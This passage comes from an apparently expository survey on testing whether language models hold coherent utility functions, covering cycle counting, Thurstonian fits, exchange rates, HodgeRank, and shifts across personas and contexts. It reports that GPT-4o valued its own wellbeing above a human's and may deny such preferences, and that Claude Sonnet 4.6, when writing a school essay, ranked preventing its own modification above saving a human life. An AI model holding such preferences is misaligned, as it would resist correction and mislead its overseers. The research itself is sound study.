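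If the options are whole plans, there may be too many to list, and the number of possible sets of wants also grows quickly as wants are added. One want for each of the 41 questions in Anthropic's interviews with Opus 5 would give more than two trillion sets. Ijima and Yawata describe a standard way to find individual conflicts without checking every set. It needs only a program or other test that checks whether a given set can be satisfied.

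To find a smallest conflict, the search starts from a conflicting set and removes wants one at a time, putting a want back if the remaining set has become satisfiable. In the report example at a cut-off of 6:

1. Removing T leaves {H, S}, which R satisfies, so T goes back.
2. Removing H leaves {T, S}, which no option satisfies, so H stays out.
3. Removing S leaves {T}, which P satisfies, so S goes back.

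The result is {T, S}. Removing S first would have led to {T, H}. With 41 wants, finding one smallest conflict by removing wants takes 41 checks. Finding all the smallest conflicts can still be impractical, and many programs therefore output each set as they find it. To find a largest satisfiable set, the search starts from a satisfiable set and adds each want that keeps it satisfiable. Ijima and Yawata train a neural network to suggest which wants to remove or add, which reduces the number of checks.

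*Recursive Online Enumeration of All Minimal Unsatisfiable Subsets* (2017) states the one assumption such methods need, that adding a constraint never makes an unsatisfiable set satisfiable. This is true of fixed conditions, but people sometimes read one sentence as modifying another. If a model wants to meet every deadline and also wants exceptions when a figure needs checking, most readers would take the second want to relax the first. The researcher should write the exception into the condition for the first want before running the search.

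### Why a conflict is not yet a fault

People often have desires that they can't all satisfy. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) gives the example of wanting to play basketball and to finish a paper today while knowing that he can't do both. He sees nothing irrational in having both desires, but thinks it would be irrational to intend to do both. Bratman (1987) developed this view into a theory that treats intentions as parts of partial plans. An agent may have conflicting desires, but it settles on some that it can achieve together, and these become its intentions.

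Bratman requires that an agent's intentions could all be part of one plan that is possible if the agent's beliefs are true. This is because people form intentions in advance to coordinate their later actions with other people and with their own other plans, and a plan that can't be carried out is no use for this. If the assistant believes that checking the figure takes ten minutes, it can consistently intend to check it and deliver within the hour. If the check actually takes a day, the assistant has a false belief, but its intentions are still consistent.

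Trying to do two incompatible things isn't necessarily a fault either. Bratman describes playing two video games at once, one with each hand, with a reward for hitting the target in either. The player knows that the machines shut down if both targets are about to be hit, so they can't hit both. But each target is hard to hit, so it still makes sense to try for both. Bratman concludes that the player doesn't intend to hit each target, even though hitting one would be intentional. Likewise, an assistant might start checking the figure while preparing a version without it, knowing that it will send only one of the two. Its work on both wouldn't show that its intentions conflict.

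Computer scientists built this distinction into belief-desire-intention agents, software designed around those three kinds of state. Cohen and Levesque's *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990) sets out principles for how the states should fit together, including when an agent may drop a goal. Rao and Georgeff's *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991) allows an agent's desires to be inconsistent but requires its goals to be consistent and, in the agent's view, achievable. A goal here is a desire the agent has chosen, and an intention is a goal it has committed to pursuing.

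Rao and Georgeff's agent also doesn't have to want everything it expects to happen. It can have the goal of getting a tooth filled, and believe that this always hurts, without having pain as a goal. Likewise, if the assistant chooses to hold the late report, we can't add "deliver late" to the list of things it wants.

Conflicting goals are a problem for agents that reason by logic, because in standard logic any statement follows from a contradiction. An agent with the goals "deliver now" and "don't deliver now" would then have every outcome as a goal. *Cognitive Agent Programming* (Van Riemsdijk, 2006) avoids this by counting something as a goal only if it follows from a consistent subset of the agent's listed goals. If the agent also has the goal of marking the error, it has the goal of delivering now with the error marked and the goal of not delivering now with the error marked, but never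 the goal of both delivering and not delivering. Conflicting goals can stay on the list because the agent takes on a new intention only if it is consistent with its existing ones. *Goals in Conflict* (Van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Meyer, 2009) is an article on the same subject.

Khan and Lespérance report in *Logical Foundations for a Rational BDI Agent Programming Language (Extended Version)* that earlier programming languages for belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents ignored an agent's other intentions when selecting a plan, for efficiency, and so could select plans that conflicted with them.

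When a language model says "I want", it could be expressing either a desire or an intention, and nobody has programmed it to store the two separately. To tell which it means, a researcher can ask what it will do in a particular case. If it says it will both deliver the report now and hold it until tomorrow, it is making a mistake in a way that merely wanting to do both is not.

### Conflicting wants can still fit one utility function

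Wants that can't all be satisfied together may still fit a single utility function, because satisfying one can make up for failing another. Suppose the cut-off is 6, T is worth 3 points when satisfied, and H and S are worth 2 each. P then scores 3, Q scores 2 and R scores 4, so the ranking is R, P, Q. If T is worth 5 instead, P moves ahead of R. Both rankings are complete and transitive, even though the wants conflict.

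The wants alone don't determine which ranking is correct. Wellman and Doyle show that a set of goals gives only a partial order of outcomes. One outcome ranks at least as high as another if it satisfies every goal the other satisfies and the two are the same in all respects that the goals don't cover. If P, Q and R are alike in those other respects, R ranks above Q because R satisfies both H and S, while Q satisfies only H. P satisfies only T, so it can't be ranked against either.

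Being able to satisfy all the wants together doesn't determine the ranking either. At a cut-off of 5, Q satisfies every want, but the order of P and R remains open because P satisfies T while R satisfies H and S. Q's first place also depends on ignoring how far each option exceeds the cut-offs, because a utility function that used the raw totals from the original table would put P first.

An assistant with these three wants might also have no consistent ranking. Its preferences could form a cycle even at a cut-off of 5, where Q satisfies all three wants. A researcher has to test the preferences themselves to rule this out.

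## Testing whether one utility function fits the answers

No utility function can represent a cycle, so a researcher can start by counting cycles. Suppose the assistant has compared every pair of options on a list and picked a winner each time. Its answers about any three options then form one of eight patterns. Six put the options in order, and the other two are cycles (A over B, B over C and C over A, or the reverse). The researcher only needs to check triples, because when every pair has a winner, any longer cycle contains three options that form a cycle.

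### Counting cycles

The number of cycles depends only on how many comparisons each option wins. In a triple that has an order, exactly one option beats both of the others, so an option that beats s others is at the top of s(s − 1)/2 ordered triples. Adding these up across all options gives the number of ordered triples, and the remaining triples are cycles. The statisticians Kendall and Smith devised this count to measure the reliability of human judges, and *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models.

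For example, suppose the assistant ranks five options in the order A, B, C, D, E, except that it picks E over A. A and B then win three comparisons each, C wins two, and D and E win one each. That gives 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 ordered triples out of 10. The other three are cycles, each containing A, E and one of the options between them. If the reversed answer had been between B and C instead, there would be no cycles, because B and C would swap places in the ranking. Reversing one answer between options k places apart creates k − 1 cycles, so reversals between distant options add the most cycles.

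A model that answered at random would produce cycles in about a quarter of all triples, which is also close to the maximum for a long list of options. Kendall and Smith's coefficient of consistency is 1 minus the number of cycles divided by the maximum possible number. With five options the maximum is five, so the assistant's three cycles give a coefficient of 0.4. A long list with cycles in 1% of triples would have a coefficient of about 0.96.

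A few cycles may be noise. Suppose the assistant would pick A over B in 66% of repeats, B over C in 66% and A over C in 79%. These shares fit the order A, B, C. But if the researcher asks each question once, the chance of a cycle is 0.66 × 0.66 × 0.21 in one direction plus 0.34 × 0.34 × 0.79 in the other, or about 18%. Taking the majority of many repeats would remove most of these cycles. Cycles would also be rarer if the preferences between the options were stronger. With shares of 98%, 98% and almost 100%, fewer than one triple in a thousand would be a cycle, even if the researcher asked each question once. The cycle rate therefore depends on the list of options as well as on the model.

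Pokharel and colleagues looked for evidence that cycles come from something other than noise. If options are equally spaced and noise affects mainly close pairs, cycles should become rarer as the list grows, because most triples then contain distant options. They had three small open models compare households applying for housing and patients in an emergency department, using the full list and shorter lists sampled from it at random. The share of cyclic triples stayed about the same as the list grew. But a random sample has the same share as the full list on average, whatever produced the answers, so this result isn't evidence against noise as the cause.

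A researcher needs to measure both how many cycles a model's answers contain and how well its rankings agree between runs. A model could pick a new ranking at random each time and follow it perfectly, which would produce no cycles even though the model had no stable preferences. Pokharel and colleagues therefore also compared the rankings from two separate runs. Llama 3 8B had the fewest cycles on all four of their datasets. Qwen2.5 7B had the most cycles on three of them, yet its rankings agreed best between runs on all four.

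### The Thurstonian model

Fitting a utility function to answers that vary between repeats requires some assumption about the noise. Mazeika and colleagues used the Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It works as follows:

1. Each option x has a mean utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x).
2. Each time a question comes up, both options receive a utility drawn at random from a normal distribution with that option's mean and variance.
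3. The respondent chooses the option with the higher draw.
4. The difference between two independent normal draws is also normal. Its mean is μ(x) − μ(y) and its variance is σ²(x) + σ²(y).

The chance of choosing x over y is therefore

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the means are 1.0 and 0.2 and each variance is 0.5, the difference in means is 0.8 and the square root of the summed variances is 1. The chance is then Φ(0.8), or about 0.79. If each variance were 2 instead, the square root would be 2 and the chance would fall to Φ(0.4), about 0.66. The shares of 66%, 66% and 79% in the example of noisy cycles are what the model predicts for means of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2 with variances of 0.5.

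To fit the model, software searches for the means and variances that make the recorded choices most probable. For 500 options, it adjusts 1,000 numbers, so the researcher should judge the result by its accuracy on held-out choices.

Adding the same amount to every mean, or multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number, leaves the predicted chances unchanged. Only ratios of differences are therefore meaningful, as with the cardinal utilities of von Neumann and Morgenstern. But those utilities come from choices between lotteries, whereas the Thurstonian model bases the size of a difference on how inconsistent the answers are. It treats an option that wins 79% of the time as further ahead than one that wins 66% of the time. If the AI always picks the same option, as a person might always take $10.01 over $10, the answers give only the order of the pair and no upper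 limit on the difference.

### Fitting 500 outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues started the current line of work in February 2025, when they fitted this utility model to the choices of 18 open and 5 proprietary language models, though an appendix lists 33 models for most of the experiments. The 500 outcomes ranged from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth. In each prompt, the researchers described two outcomes, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and allowed only A or B as an answer. They asked each question ten times for most experiments, and they averaged the answers over both orders of the options.

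The researchers asked about only some of the pairs. They began with a random selection in which every outcome appeared equally often, and fitted the utility model to the answers. They then added pairs whose outcomes had close fitted means and had appeared in few comparisons, and refitted the model. This takes fewer questions than choosing pairs at random, because some answers are predictable, such as the one about a kayak and an asteroid. The added pairs are harder than average, so a cycle rate or accuracy estimated from them alone would make the AI model look less consistent than it is.

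The chance of a cycle in a randomly chosen triple fell below 1% in the largest models, compared with 25% for random answers. Still, 1% of the 20.7 million possible triples is about 207,000 cycles. The fitted utilities also predicted held-out choices more accurately in larger models. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models form value systems in a meaningful sense, and that these become more coherent as models grow. The cycle counts and held-out accuracy support the claim about coherence. The claim that models have value systems needs more evidence, which the researchers sought in several further tests.

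One of these tests used lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. The researchers fitted a utility to the lottery itself and compared it with the average utility of the two prizes. The two figures were closer in larger models. This was also true when the model had to supply the probabilities, as when a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was compared with the individual candidates winning it. The test matters because utility differences inferred from noise may not behave like those inferred from gambles. But a shrinking error is modest evidence, because any model that ranks a fifty-fifty lottery between its two prizes will have an error of at most half the difference between their utilities.

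Another test looked for things that models value as a means to something else. The researchers wrote 20 short scenarios, each with two starting states that could lead to either of two endings. For example, one starting state might lead to the good ending 70% of the time and the other 20% of the time. In larger models, the utility of a starting state was closer to what the endings and their probabilities implied. The match was much worse when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making a promotion less likely.

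The models also answered questions in their own words, such as which painting they would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility a little over 60% of the time. Predicting one winner from a long list is harder than predicting the winner of a pair, so 60% is compatible with high held-out accuracy. Still, the ranking often failed to predict the answer, and naming a painting is only a stated choice.

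Mazeika and colleagues trained probes to predict each outcome's mean and variance from the model's activations. In the largest models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. Mazeika and colleagues take this as evidence that the model represents utilities internally. This evidence is weaker than that of Gilg and colleagues, who changed the activations and saw the choices change.

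### The exchange rates

The best-known result concerns how many lives of one kind a model would trade for lives of another. For each group, Mazeika and colleagues fitted utility as a function of the number N of people:

U(N) = a ln N + b

The researchers then calculated how many lives in one group had the same utility as one life in another. By this method, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and about ten Christian lives for one atheist life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The researchers note that GPT-4o may deny such preferences if asked directly.

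These ratios depend heavily on the slope a, which measures how much the model responds to the number of people. Suppose two groups have the same a, and b is 0.23 higher for one of them. If a is 0.1, one life from the favoured group is worth e^(0.23/0.1), or about ten, from the other. If a is 0.5, it is worth only about 1.6. In both cases, with variances of 0.5, the model would pick the favoured group 59% of the time when the groups were the same size. A ratio of ten can therefore mean that the model strongly favours one group, or that it slightly favours that group and its choices depend little on how many people are at stake. Reporting a along with the ratio would help readers tell which is the case.

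Mazeika and colleagues also found that the utilities of different companies' models become more alike as the models become more capable. They suggest that overlapping training data causes this. If so, a fitted utility function may partly reflect what many models have learned about which things people describe as good or bad.

### What a high fit can hide

Later work supports the finding that models' choices mostly form an order. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reported mean held-out accuracy of 94% across seven models. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found few cycles in choices between investments. But the way a researcher asks the questions can also produce a high fit.

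Forced-choice questions hide any pairs of outcomes that the model would leave unranked if it had that option. Mazeika and colleagues treat larger models' greater confidence in their answers as a sign of completeness, meaning that the model can compare any two outcomes. But a model could be confident about which letter to print and still have no view about how the two outcomes compare.

Mazeika and colleagues asked each question with the options in both orders and averaged the answers. Even the best models they tested sometimes picked the same letter after the options were swapped. On such questions, GPT-4o favoured A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured B. Averaging turns these answers into an even split, which the researchers interpret as indifference. For example, GPT-4o answered A in both orders when the options were $3,000 and a car, but it consistently chose $10,000 over the car and the car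 over $1,000. Averaging also improved held-out accuracy for many models.

A position effect that outweighs weak preferences would explain both observations equally well. GPT-4o might slightly prefer the car to $3,000 but still choose by the option's letter. Asking about amounts between $1,000 and $10,000 would show how wide the range is in which the letter determines the answer. A wide range would mean that the even splits hide many weak preferences.

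The accuracy also depends on the list of options, because an obvious feature may already sort it. Suppose a model can only sort 500 outcomes into five equal-sized grades, from terrible to excellent, and picks at random between outcomes of the same grade. About 20% of pairs would have two outcomes of the same grade. A fitted utility would predict half of those correctly by chance and all of the other pairs, for an accuracy of about 90%. With ten grades, the accuracy would be about 95%. So an accuracy of 94% doesn't show that a model has a fine-grained ranking of 500 outcomes. A researcher can check for this by comparing the fitted utilities with a simple baseline, such as a judge's rating of how good each outcome is for people, and by reporting the accuracy for close pairs separately.

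### When the order is right but the sizes are not

Held-out accuracy measures only how often the fitted utility function predicts which option the assistant prefers. The function can predict every choice correctly and still misrepresent how strong the preferences are. Suppose the assistant prefers A to B with a strength of 2, B to C with a strength of 1, and A to C with a strength of 0.6. These preferences contain no cycle and rank the options A, B, C. But if strengths are differences in utility, the strength of the preference for A over C should be 2 + 1 = 3, not 0.6.

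To find the utilities that come closest, we minimise the sum of the squared errors. When there is an answer for every pair, this amounts to averaging each option's leads over all the options, counting its lead over itself as zero:

- A: (0 + 2 + 0.6)/3 = 0.87
- B: (−2 + 0 + 1)/3 = −0.33
- C: (−0.6 − 1 + 0)/3 = −0.53

The table compares the resulting differences with the original strengths.

| Pair | Strength | Difference in fitted utility | Remainder |
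| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A over B | 2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| B over C | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| A over C | 0.6 | 1.4 | −0.8 |

The fit gets all three winners right, but it turns A over C from the weakest preference into the strongest. Subtracting the fitted strengths from the original ones leaves a pure cycle, with a strength of 0.8 for A over B, B over C and C over A. The squared original strengths sum to 5.36 and the squared remainders to 1.92, so 36% of the squared strength is cyclic.

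This method is HodgeRank, which Jiang, Lim, Yao and Ye published in 2011. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa explain the mathematics in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026). Any set of strengths covering every pair splits in exactly one way into a part that comes from utilities and a part that runs in cycles. The squared sizes of the two parts add up to the squared size of the whole, so each part's share can be given as a percentage. If some pairs are missing, there can also be a part that runs around longer loops.

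A similar problem can appear in choice shares. If the strengths are log-odds, the assistant picks A over B 88% of the time, B over C 73% and A over C only 65%. Under a Thurstonian model in which every option has the same variance, A must beat C at least 88% of the time. With unequal variances the figure can be lower, but it must still be at least 73%. So no Thurstonian fit can reproduce all three shares, although one could predict which option wins each pair.

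Okahara and colleagues warn that fitting a statistical model that assumes no cycles to data that has them distorts the ranking, and that the distortion is worst when the data records only wins and losses. Their alternative method estimates the ordered and cyclic parts together and gives the uncertainty of each. They tested it on simulations and on records of dominance among animals, so how well it works for language models is still unknown. They also cite work that explains cycles as a mixture of several consistent orders, which could easily apply to an AI with several wants. For example, the AI might compare A with B on punctuality but A with C on possible harm. A single list of utilities would then blend the two rankings without matching either.

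### Asking for the same value in two ways

Researchers can also test magnitudes by asking for the same quantity in different ways. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) did this with prices in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. They gave six models a short description of a person's preferences and asked two kinds of question. One asked for the most the person would pay for an item, such as a flight. The other showed two items with prices and asked how much to add to or subtract from the second price to make the person indifferent between the two offers.

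A model's answers about the most a person would pay for two options can be checked against its answers about what price change would make the person indifferent between them. Suppose a model says that a person would pay at most $400 for one flight and $450 for another, and that the flights cost $300 and $320. The person would gain $100 from buying the first and $130 from buying the second, so the second price could rise by $30 before the person became indifferent between the flights. If the model says $60 when asked directly how much that price could rise, no single set of dollar values fits its answers.

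Ford and colleagues asked each model 300 questions, repeating each question 15 times, each time in a new conversation. The questions covered flights, apartments and hotels, with three descriptions of a person for each, making nine groups. For each group, they found the dollar values that best matched the average answers, without assuming which features made an item valuable. They then tested whether the remaining error was too large to be explained by chance variation between repeats. Every model failed the joint test of whether all nine groups were consistent. Five models failed in all nine groups, and Qwen 3.6 27B failed in four.

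With enough repeats, a test like this will detect differences too small to matter, so the size of the error is more informative. The table gives the typical remaining error as a percentage of the average price. The last column shows in how many of the 48 comparisons the answers to the two kinds of question clearly favoured different offers.

| Model | Flights | Apartments | Hotels | Preferred offer reversed |
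| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 5 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 1 |

The errors for hotels look much worse, but Ford and colleagues caution that the three designs differ. For each description of a person, the hotel fit adjusted only 3 values to match answers to 23 questions, while the flight fit adjusted 19 values for 38 questions. This extra flexibility probably explains part of the better fit for flights. The number of failed tests can also mislead. Qwen failed the fewest but had the largest error for hotels, probably because its answers varied more between repeats, which makes an inconsistency harder to establish and adds to the measured error.

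The two kinds of question gave significantly different results in 42% to 88% of comparisons, depending on the model. The researchers also ran the triangle test in dollars, comparing the answer to a direct question about two offers with the sum of two smaller steps through an offer in between. The sum differed significantly from the direct answer in 6% to 69% of cases, and these differences were generally smaller than those between the two kinds of question.

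The models in this study were judging what a described person would pay, not stating their own wants. The study also had no human participants, and people give inconsistent prices too. The test assumes that a dollar is worth the same however much the person has already spent, which someone on a tight budget might reasonably reject. Even so, the result gives reason for caution about the prices a model states. For example, the number of hours of delay an assistant says it would accept to have a figure checked may not match the value implied by its choices between specific reports. Asking both ways would show how large the gap is.

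### Sensitivity to irrelevant features

For open models, a researcher can measure the strength of a preference without repeating the question. Just before a model produces a word, it gives every possible next word a score, called a logit. The software divides the scores by a setting called temperature and converts them into probabilities. If A and B have logits u(A) and u(B) and the temperature is τ, then

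ln( P(A) / P(B) ) = ( u(A) − u(B) ) / τ

Buchanan and Foster point out that this is exactly the conditional logit, a standard model of choice in economics. It resembles the Thurstonian model but assumes a different shape for the noise. Economists must estimate the hidden utilities from people's choices, but here the researcher can read the scores directly.

The formula also shows that choice shares depend on temperature, a software setting. For the same model, a difference of 0.8 in the logits gives A a 69% share at a temperature of 1 and an 83% share at 0.5. Comparing the strength of two models' preferences by their choice shares therefore requires some care. Even at the same temperature, one model's logits may be more spread out than the other's.

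The equivalence doesn't establish that a model has stable preferences. Logits are numbers, so within a single prompt they always put the options in order. A test of stability has to check whether the scores from separate prompts agree. Buchanan and Foster ran such a test in June 2026 on twelve models, seven of them open. Each prompt described two investment portfolios by expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk, and the model had to reply with one letter.

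The models responded consistently to what the portfolios offered. Every model favoured a portfolio with a higher return and a lower risk than the other. When the researchers gradually changed a portfolio from worse to better than a fixed alternative, the models' preference switched to it, as it should. Transitivity scores ranged from 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to 1.000 for four models. Random answers would score 0.5, because the score covers only triples whose first two answers already form a chain, such as A over B and B over C.

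The models did much worse when something irrelevant changed. Buchanan and Foster offered them two identical portfolios, so each option's letter should have received half of the probability. Nine of the twelve models gave one letter more than 95% on average. The models lose nothing by favoring a letter here, since the portfolios are the same, and Mazeika and colleagues' account of indifference would predict this behavior. The result doesn't show whether the same bias hides weak preferences between options that differ.

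In another test, the researchers added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others. Under the independence of irrelevant alternatives, this should not change the odds between the original two. Scores, where 1 means no change, ranged from 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B (a 17% change in the odds) down to 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B (a fifteenfold change). In the late-report example, this would be as if adding the option of deleting the report changed how strongly the assistant favoured holding it over delivering it. A fifteenfold change rarely affects which option wins when the odds are 1,000 to 1, but it can easily do so when they are 2 to 1.

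These scores don't rank the models fairly. Llama 3.1 8B's logits respond to the portfolios about one-fortieth as much as Gemma 4's, so its odds can't change much. A model with hardly any preferences would score close to 1. Dividing the change by the typical strength of the model's preferences would give a better comparison.

Buchanan and Foster also fitted a simple utility function that rewards expected return and penalises risk. All twelve models were averse to risk, but the size of the penalty varied nearly fourfold. For example, suppose one portfolio has a 10% return and a standard deviation of 30%, and another has a 14% return and a standard deviation of 40%. The function fitted to Qwen 3 8B scores the riskier portfolio higher, while the one fitted to Ministral 3 8B scores the safer portfolio higher. These results cover immediate answers about one kind of decision, and a model that reasons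 at length before answering might choose differently.

The researchers then trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, one with a risk penalty of 0.0001 and the other with 0.0045. On portfolios that the model hadn't seen in training, the estimated penalties were 0.000087 and 0.00456. Both are close to their targets. The paper says each target lies within the estimate's 95% interval, but by its own standard errors each lies just outside. Training also almost removed the model's preference for one letter over the other when the portfolios were identical.

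Mazeika and colleagues had done something similar with a broader set of outcomes. They trained the same model to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. Developers can therefore train a coherent set of preferences into a model, at least in its answers to such questions. A researcher can't tell from a good fit whether a ranking came from the text the model first learned from or from a later choice by its developers.

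## Testing whether the fit holds across personas and contexts

A utility function fitted to a model's answers describes whatever produced them, and a different prompt can produce different answers. Before pooling answers from several prompts, a researcher has to decide whose goal they are looking for. It could be the goal of the trained network, which produces every persona, of the default persona, which answers when no prompt asks for another character, or of a single conversation, including everything its text has established so far.

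This choice determines which answers belong in the fit. A fit for the network should include answers under every persona, including evil ones. A fit for the default persona leaves out prompts that assign a character but covers the full range of ordinary work, from debugging to condolence letters. A fit for one conversation uses only questions asked at one point in it. The researcher can copy the text up to that point and ask each question in a separate copy, so that no answer affects another.

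### How pooling hides a disagreement

Suppose one persona picks A over B 90% of the time and another does so 10% of the time. If both give the same number of answers, A is picked in 50% of the pooled answers. A Thurstonian fit to the pooled answers then gives A and B the same mean utility, as if the model were indifferent, although neither persona is. Separate fits would predict 90% of the choices correctly, while the pooled fit would predict 50%.

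The pooled result also depends on how many questions the researcher happened to ask each persona. If three quarters of the answers come from the first persona, the pooled share choosing A is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%. The fit then shows a moderate preference for A, which neither persona has.

Overall accuracy may not reveal the problem. Suppose the personas prefer the same option in 90 pairs out of 100, and each picks it 95% of the time. On the other ten pairs, they oppose each other as before. The pooled fit predicts 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 90.5% of choices, against 94.5% for separate fits. Someone who saw only the 90.5% would probably conclude that one utility function was enough.

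### One internal direction under several personas

Gilg and colleagues studied Gemma-3-27B as the default Assistant and also prompted it to be a mathematician, a strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, an evil character called Damien Kross, and Aura, an AI that believes it has subjective experience. For each persona, they recorded choices between tasks from the pool of 6,000 and fitted a separate Thurstonian model. No two personas' utilities had a correlation above 0.51, and the evil persona's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the Assistant's.

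The researchers trained the main probe only on the Assistant, with no persona prompt, using 4,000 tasks to fit it, 1,000 to tune it and 1,000 to test it. The probe also worked on unfamiliar topics. When the researchers left one of 14 topics out of training and tested the probe on it, the correlation between the probe's predictions and the fitted utilities was 0.83 for Gemma and 0.87 for Qwen-3.5-122B.

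They then applied this probe to Gemma's activations under the other personas. If the probe detected only what the Assistant would like, its scores should correlate with another persona's utilities no better than the Assistant's own utilities do. For the evil persona, that baseline correlation is −0.15, but the probe reached +0.24. The probe beat the baseline for all six personas, and probes trained on each of the other personas also beat the corresponding baselines in every combination.

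The transfer is far from complete. A correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the evil persona's utilities. When the researchers trained probes on one of the six non-default personas and tested them on another, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.43 with the tested persona's utilities and 0.67 with the training persona's. The probes therefore carried over much of the training persona's own preferences as well as whatever the personas share.

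Harmful tasks gave the clearest sign of something shared across personas. The researchers paired each of 500 harmful tasks with a harmless rewrite and inserted a compliant reply after each version. The probe scored the harmful versions 4.52 points lower on average under the Assistant, but 1.15 points higher under the evil persona. The probe's weights were the same for both, so the change of sign came from Gemma's activations. The comparison probe, which captures only what a text is about, still scored the harmful versions lower under the evil persona. Aura's prompt didn't reverse the sign, so a persona prompt alone isn't enough to reverse it.

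In the steering test, the researchers add the probe's direction to one task's activations and subtract it from the other's. This had a large effect under every persona. With the Assistant's probe, steering moved the chance that Gemma chose the first task from about 5% to about 95% on average across the six prompted personas. It could also make the evil persona choose harmless tasks, against its prompt, which suggests that the direction doesn't simply mean "do what the persona prompt asks".

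In open-ended replies, the same direction made the evil persona more evil, raising a judge's rating from 3.14 to 4.9, while the Assistant's rating stayed near 1, the bottom of the scale. The best reading of these results is that Gemma has an internal direction for something like "preferred", and the persona determines what counts as preferred.

Two personas can share a direction and still prefer different things, just as two voters can fill in the same ballot form and vote for opposite parties. So the result gives no reason to pool the Assistant's choices with the evil persona's, and it doesn't show that the network has a goal of its own.

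Other findings in the study limit the result further:

- On Qwen, the harmful-task scores moved towards the harmless ones under the evil persona but did not overtake them. Steering barely worked there. In a trial with ten pairs of tasks, it changed the chance of a choice by at most 6 percentage points at a strength that worked well on Gemma, and by 5 to 17 points at greater strengths, with no steady trend.
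- When the researchers trained a sadistic persona into Qwen's weights, probes hardly transferred between it and the Assistant (correlations of −0.10 and 0.05). Transfer did occur for characters that other researchers had trained into the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, so the reason for the failure isn't clear.
- Removing the direction from Gemma's activations left 98% to 99% of its choices unchanged. The direction can control choices, but Gemma doesn't need it to make them.

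### Changing the task without changing the persona

Even a request for an essay or a post, which is more common than a request for an evil persona, can change the fitted utilities. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same forced choices in five contexts: writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and answering the bare question. The models could reason briefly before choosing. The researchers asked about every pair of 50 outcomes 20 times in each context and fitted separate utilities for each.

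The broad order hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But a list that runs from a cure for Alzheimer's to nuclear war will produce a high correlation as long as the extremes stay in place. Agreement could be much lower within a single subject. When Qwen3-30B ranked outcomes about human life, the correlation between the two most different contexts was only 0.42. On average across the models, 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts.

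Some of the changes affect wants that interest safety researchers. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a modification of the AI above preventing one human death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three contexts. Someone who tested only the bare question would have concluded that the model puts human lives first in every region.

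Exchange rates between outcomes also changed across contexts. Trhlik and colleagues calculated each rate by dividing one outcome's utility by another's, with "no change" set to zero. For the median pair, the largest rate was 2.47 times the smallest. That difference may partly reflect noise, because the largest of five noisy estimates will exceed the smallest even if the true rate is constant, and a ratio can jump when its denominator is near zero. Fitting the utilities twice in the same context, with fresh answers each time, would show how much of the 2.47 is noise.

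The evidence that context matters more than wording is stronger in their other experiment, where the models compared countries on traits such as "better vibes" or life expectancy. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the context made a significant difference in 22 of 60 tests, while paraphrasing did so in 3 of 30. Changing the temperature did so in 8 of 150, about what chance alone would produce at the usual 5% threshold. The bare question moved all five models' rankings towards richer countries, relative to each model's average across contexts, so it wasn't a neutral midpoint either.

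The models' preferences may not have changed. A model writing a Reddit post may choose whichever option suits Reddit. Sonnet 4.6, for example, ranked debts higher in that context, perhaps because owing money makes a better story than receiving it. Trhlik and colleagues say they did not separate a change in preference from a change in what the model infers the user wants. The distinction may not matter for predicting what the model will write, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to honour the model's wishes.

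Models also differ in how much they respond to context. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested 30 models on choices between short-term and long-term rewards in eight scenarios. For some models, the share of long-term choices changed by more than 20 percentage points between scenarios, while for others it barely changed. A researcher therefore can't assume that one model is stable across contexts because another is.

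Changing the language seems to have less effect. According to Trhlik and colleagues, the coherence that Mazeika and colleagues found persisted when the questions were translated into seven languages and when unrelated text came before them. This may be because these changes leave the model's task the same. The checks also concern coherence, and a model could have a coherent ranking in each language even if the rankings differed between languages.

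### Short answers and long ones

Models answer a forced choice with one letter, but much of what they write runs to several paragraphs. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, compared the values models express at the two lengths. They used 1,360 everyday dilemmas from an existing dataset, which links each action to a set of values. In one, Emma has to decide whether to disclose her health status. The dataset links disclosing to honesty and courage, among other values, and keeping quiet to privacy and independence.

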